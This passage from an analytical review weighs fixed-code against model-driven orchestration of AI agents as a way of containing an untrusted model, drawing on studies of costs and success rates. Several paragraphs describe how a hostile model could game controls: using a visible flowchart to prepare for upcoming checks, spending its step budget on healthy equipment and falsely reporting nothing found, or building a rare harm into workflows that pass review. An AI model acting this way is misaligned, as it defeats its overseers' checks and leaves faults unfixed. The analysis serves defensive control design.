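The savings are much clearer, with fixed code using up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. For two of the more complex groups of programs, the model-driven version often needed 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while the fixed version needed about 400,000 to 700,000. In one of those groups, whose programs read and write files, a successful translation cost more than $140 with the model-driven version and about $40 with the fixed one. Lwin and Kumar attribute the difference to the model's repeated reasoning about what to do next and its open-ended retries.

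A company could combine the two methods by running the code-driven version on every program first and passing only the failures to the model-driven version. If a tenth of the programs failed, the average cost would be roughly $54 ($40 + 0.1 × $140). The paper doesn't report whether the two methods failed on the same programs, so it is unclear how many of those failures the model-driven version would translate successfully.

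Translation also suits fixed code unusually well because the stages are known in advance and tests can check the result. Lwin and Kumar caution that fixed code may have fewer advantages where such tests are weak or missing.

### Giving the model the whole procedure

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss. The study simulated customer-service conversations about travel bookings, problems with Zoom, and insurance claims. Each task had a flowchart of the steps, such as asking for missing documents before making an offer.

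In one version, LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, tracked the current step and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the instructions for that step only. At each branch, it made an extra model call to choose which path to follow. In the other version, the same model received the whole flowchart in its prompt and chose each next step itself. The researchers ran 200 conversations per job with each version.

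| Job | Steps in flowchart | Failures with LangGraph | Failures with full flowchart | Cost with LangGraph | Cost with full flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 24% | 11.5% | $0.077 | $0.103 |
| Zoom support | 14 | 9% | 0.5% | $0.054 | $0.076 |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 17% | 5% | $0.174 | $0.223 |

Claude also played the customers and judged which conversations had failed, so its judgments might have been biased toward one style of answer. When Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same conversations, it found no significant difference, in two of the three jobs, in how naturally the agent handled changes. But it also rated the full-flowchart version higher on completing the procedure, using information correctly and staying consistent.

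This is good evidence against that design, but it doesn't isolate how much a fixed order reduces usefulness. The flowchart fixed which steps could follow each step, but a model still chose the branch. More importantly, LangGraph also limited the information the model received. In one travel conversation, the agent asked the same question three times before it offered any options. An agent given the whole procedure is less likely to repeat itself like this, whether code or a model controls the order.

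Dennis and colleagues did not test a version in which code controls the order and the model reads the full flowchart at every step. Such a test would help to separate the two effects. In the COBOL experiment, where both versions gave the model the same information, the loss was far smaller. This suggests, though only tentatively because the tasks were very different, that limiting the model's information causes a large part of the loss.

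Showing the model the full flowchart would usually weaken security only slightly, because the model still couldn't change the procedure. A hostile model could use the flowchart to prepare for upcoming checks, though, so a designer might leave out the details of those checks.

The version without an external orchestrator completed 95 per cent of the insurance conversations, but no code stopped it from offering a settlement before establishing what the policy covered.

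### A leaderboard result

The strongest result in favour of fixed code comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested their agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Their program ran the agent's loop and called Claude Sonnet 4.6 to make judgements within it. The agent completed 86.8 per cent of tasks in at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1 per cent on the benchmark's public leaderboard, with up to 100 steps.

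The two percentages don't seem to cover the same tasks. Qi and colleagues tested three kinds of task, while the leaderboard's overall figure appears to include more. A comparison by kind of task is fairer:

| Kind of task | Qi and colleagues' agent | Same model on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome web browser | 93.5% | 78.5% |
| Several applications | 80.0% | 60.2% |
| Operating system | 100% | 91.7% |

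A gap of 8 to 20 percentage points remains, but the orchestrator may not be the only cause. A leaderboard compares finished systems, which can also differ in their prompts, tools, screen descriptions and error recovery. Developers can improve a harness after seeing which tasks it fails. Step counts are also hard to compare, because one system may do more per step than another.

Qi and colleagues report no test that isolates the effect of orchestration. That would require running their own agent twice with the same tools and prompts, once with code choosing the order of steps and once with Claude choosing it. Their result shows that an agent with fixed-code orchestration can do very well on desktop tasks, but not how much the fixed code contributed.

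### Teams with a central orchestrator

Fixed programs often split work between several model calls, so it is useful to know when splitting helps. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises a comparison of 180 agent configurations for Google Research. The full paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), now covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks.

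The researchers compared a single agent with several kinds of team. In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives subtasks to workers and combines their results. The orchestrator is a model, so the experiment measures the effect of central coordination by a model and does not compare code with a model.

| Work | Single agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
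| Web research | 31.8% | About the same | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to split into separate tasks. One worker can read news about regulation while another reads a company's official filings and a third assesses the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings.

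The order of steps matters much more in the Minecraft tasks. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team sent one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it. The teams and the single agents had the same total budget, so messages between agents left less of it for the work. Across all six benchmarks, centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

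Kim and colleagues' most robust finding was that teams help less once a single agent can complete more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that better models will need less help from a team. This threshold doesn't explain every result, because centralised teams also did worse on the command-line tasks, where a single agent completed only 34.4 per cent. That evidence is thin, however, because each configuration attempted only 20 command-line tasks and 20 software repairs, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on each result.

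Kim and Liu present central coordination as a safety feature. By their measure, agents that worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused. When Kim and colleagues counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Both measures concern accidental errors.

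### Work that nobody can map in advance

Most of the evidence above comes from jobs with a known procedure, where fixed code should do well. The case for model-driven orchestration is strongest in exploratory work, because the right next step depends on the result of the last one.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. In one, the orchestrator had to create and direct agents that explored an unknown map, found keys and opened chests. In another, the agents searched the web to fill in a large table. The orchestrator could not use tools itself, so it depended on its agents.

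GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, averaging 50.5 across the eight tasks, compared with 24.4 for the best single agent. On the web searches, GPT-5.4 scored 38.7 and the best single agent scored 8.1. But the single agents all used the smaller models that served as workers, so this is partly a comparison between a strong model and weaker ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a closer comparison because it was tested both as an orchestrator and alone. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, and it scored higher as an orchestrator on six of the eight tasks. On the other two, its score fell from 3.2 to 2.0 for finding the causes of computer failures and from 40.1 to 34.3 for downloading sets of files. But the orchestrator could hand work to other models, which may explain part of the improvement.

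These results show that a model can organise varied work fairly well, but Gao and colleagues did not test a version with code as the orchestrator. The models they tested also found exploration difficult, and the best score on the unknown map was only 10.3.

Developers are also training models to be orchestrators. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5, and reports that it can direct up to 100 agents through 1,500 steps. For the next version, Moonshot reports up to 300 agents and 4,000 steps. These figures don't measure the quality of the agents' work. But if training makes models better at orchestration, using a fixed program for exploratory work will probably sacrifice more usefulness than it does now.

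Research is another natural use for model-driven orchestration. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) describes agents that tried to improve a system for finding relevant telecom support tickets. Their best design clearly outperformed a similar one built by people, but it did not beat the organisation's best system, which people had designed to combine several models and re-rank the results.

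A designer can combine central control with coordination among the agents themselves. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) tested a range of settings between the two. Settings in the middle were the most accurate on several tasks, while settings at or near the ends did better on others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises starting with a fixed workflow and using an agent only when the job requires open-ended exploration or steps that change with the results.

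Code can limit the loop even when a model chooses the steps, as Qi and colleagues propose. Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a network fault. Code could allow it at most 40 steps, give it tools that only read data, and require a person to approve any repair. The agent could then follow the evidence to any data those tools can read.

This arrangement loses usefulness only when the search needs more than 40 steps or a tool the designer left out, or when waiting for approval delays the repair. But a hostile agent, though it couldn't change the network, could use all 40 steps on healthy equipment and report that it found nothing, leaving the fault in place.

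### Turning repeated work into code

If the same fault keeps coming back, the agent doesn't need to explore it every time. Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, describes how Microsoft's cloud-networking division gradually turns repeated investigations into fixed workflows. The system handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month, and a workflow goes through these stages:

1. **Exploration.** An agent investigates a new kind of incident. It can read data freely, but a person has to approve any change to the network. The investigation typically uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens.
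2. **Capture.** If the repair works, software extracts a template from the record of the agent's actions. It identifies the conditions the agent responded to and replaces details such as device names with variables.
3. **Hybrid workflow.** Code takes over the order of the steps, and a model only interprets or classifies information. This requires at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, and at least 90 per cent of the runs must have followed the same sequence. A hybrid run uses about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.
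4. **Fully fixed workflow.** Code replaces the remaining model calls. This requires at least 50 successful hybrid runs, model classifications that are at least 99 per cent consistent, and a person's review of the code. The workflow then uses no tokens.

A workflow that fails goes back to an earlier stage. In one case, a software update on network devices changed the format of a command's output, and a fully fixed workflow could no longer read it. The system went back to using a model for that step and returned to fixed code after a series of successful runs.

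At launch, agents handled almost every incident. Eight months later, fully fixed workflows handled about 45 per cent, hybrid workflows about 30 per cent and agents about 25 per cent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70 per cent while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so the total cost fell by more than 40 per cent (2 × 0.3 = 0.6).

Malik's token figures make this saving plausible. At the midpoint of each range, an exploratory run uses 30,000 tokens and a hybrid run 3,000. The mix of runs after eight months would then average 8,400 tokens per incident, 72 per cent less than at launch. But this was one organisation's experience rather than a controlled comparison, and changes in prices, models or the kinds of incident could also have affected the cost.

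The figures suggest that fixed code can take over a large share of the work where problems recur. They would be less favourable in a business where most problems are new. Even at Microsoft, a quarter of incidents needed an agent after eight months.

Malik argues that each promotion preserves or improves safety, because fixed code is easier to reproduce and inspect. This is convincing for accidental errors, but an untrusted model could build in a harm that rarely appears. If a workflow did harm on one incident in 100, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of completing 60 runs without harm (0.99⁶⁰), so the human review of the final code would matter more than the clean record.

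### Which restriction causes the loss?

A designer who uses fixed code to contain an untrusted model usually adds checks, limits what the model sees and gives some of the work to weaker trusted models. Each of these measures makes the system less useful in a different way, and a designer can often reduce one of these losses without giving up the other measures.

| Restriction | Measured effect | Why the figure is uncertain |
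|---|---|---|
| Fixing the order | 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points fewer fully successful COBOL translations, but up to 3.5 times fewer tokens | No confidence intervals, and only one kind of work |
| Limiting information | 8.5 to 12.5 points more failed customer-service conversations | Includes mistakes in choosing branches |
| Checking actions | Completed tasks fell from 53 to 29 per cent with SPA's label checks | A small model planned the work, with no second attempt |
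| Using weaker models | 12.6 points lower on web research | A preliminary test of mixed teams |

These figures come from different tasks, so nobody can add them up or rank them reliably. But a poor result from a heavily restricted system isn't good evidence against fixed-code orchestration, because the fixed order may have caused only a small part of the loss.

Fixing the order of steps seems to sacrifice little usefulness when the procedure is known and tests can check the result. The loss could be large on exploratory work, but SwarmBench doesn't measure it because it has no fixed-code version. Someone also has to write and maintain the program. Qi and colleagues needed only about 150 lines of code for each agent's main loop, but the network update shows that even a workflow that has run well for months can need changes.

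How much limiting a model's information reduces its usefulness depends on what is withheld. A model that translates one self-contained program may need nothing else, while a customer-service agent has to remember where the conversation is going. In Kaer, the effect of the fixed list of failure reasons varied between models.

SPA's label checks greatly reduced the number of completed tasks, while Kaer's output checker reduced it very little with the GPT models. If a design loses too much usefulness, it may help to look at which checks reject good work before giving the model more control over the order of steps.

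Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed strong and weaker models on web research. Centralised teams that mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong workers scored 42 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when every model was strong. With OpenAI's and Google's models, the same mix scored lower than the all-strong team.

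This is mildly encouraging for a designer who wants a weaker trusted model to plan and a stronger untrusted model to do the work. The reverse, with an untrusted planner and trusted workers, seems to lose more usefulness and to give the untrusted model more control.

All these experiments on orchestration measured ordinary performance, not resistance to a model working against its users, so a higher success rate doesn't mean a system is safer. If the model is hostile, designers may need to use stricter checks and give it less information than these experiments did, which would probably reduce usefulness further. Fixing the order of steps should reduce usefulness by about the same amount as before, because the program follows the same steps whether or not the model is hostile.
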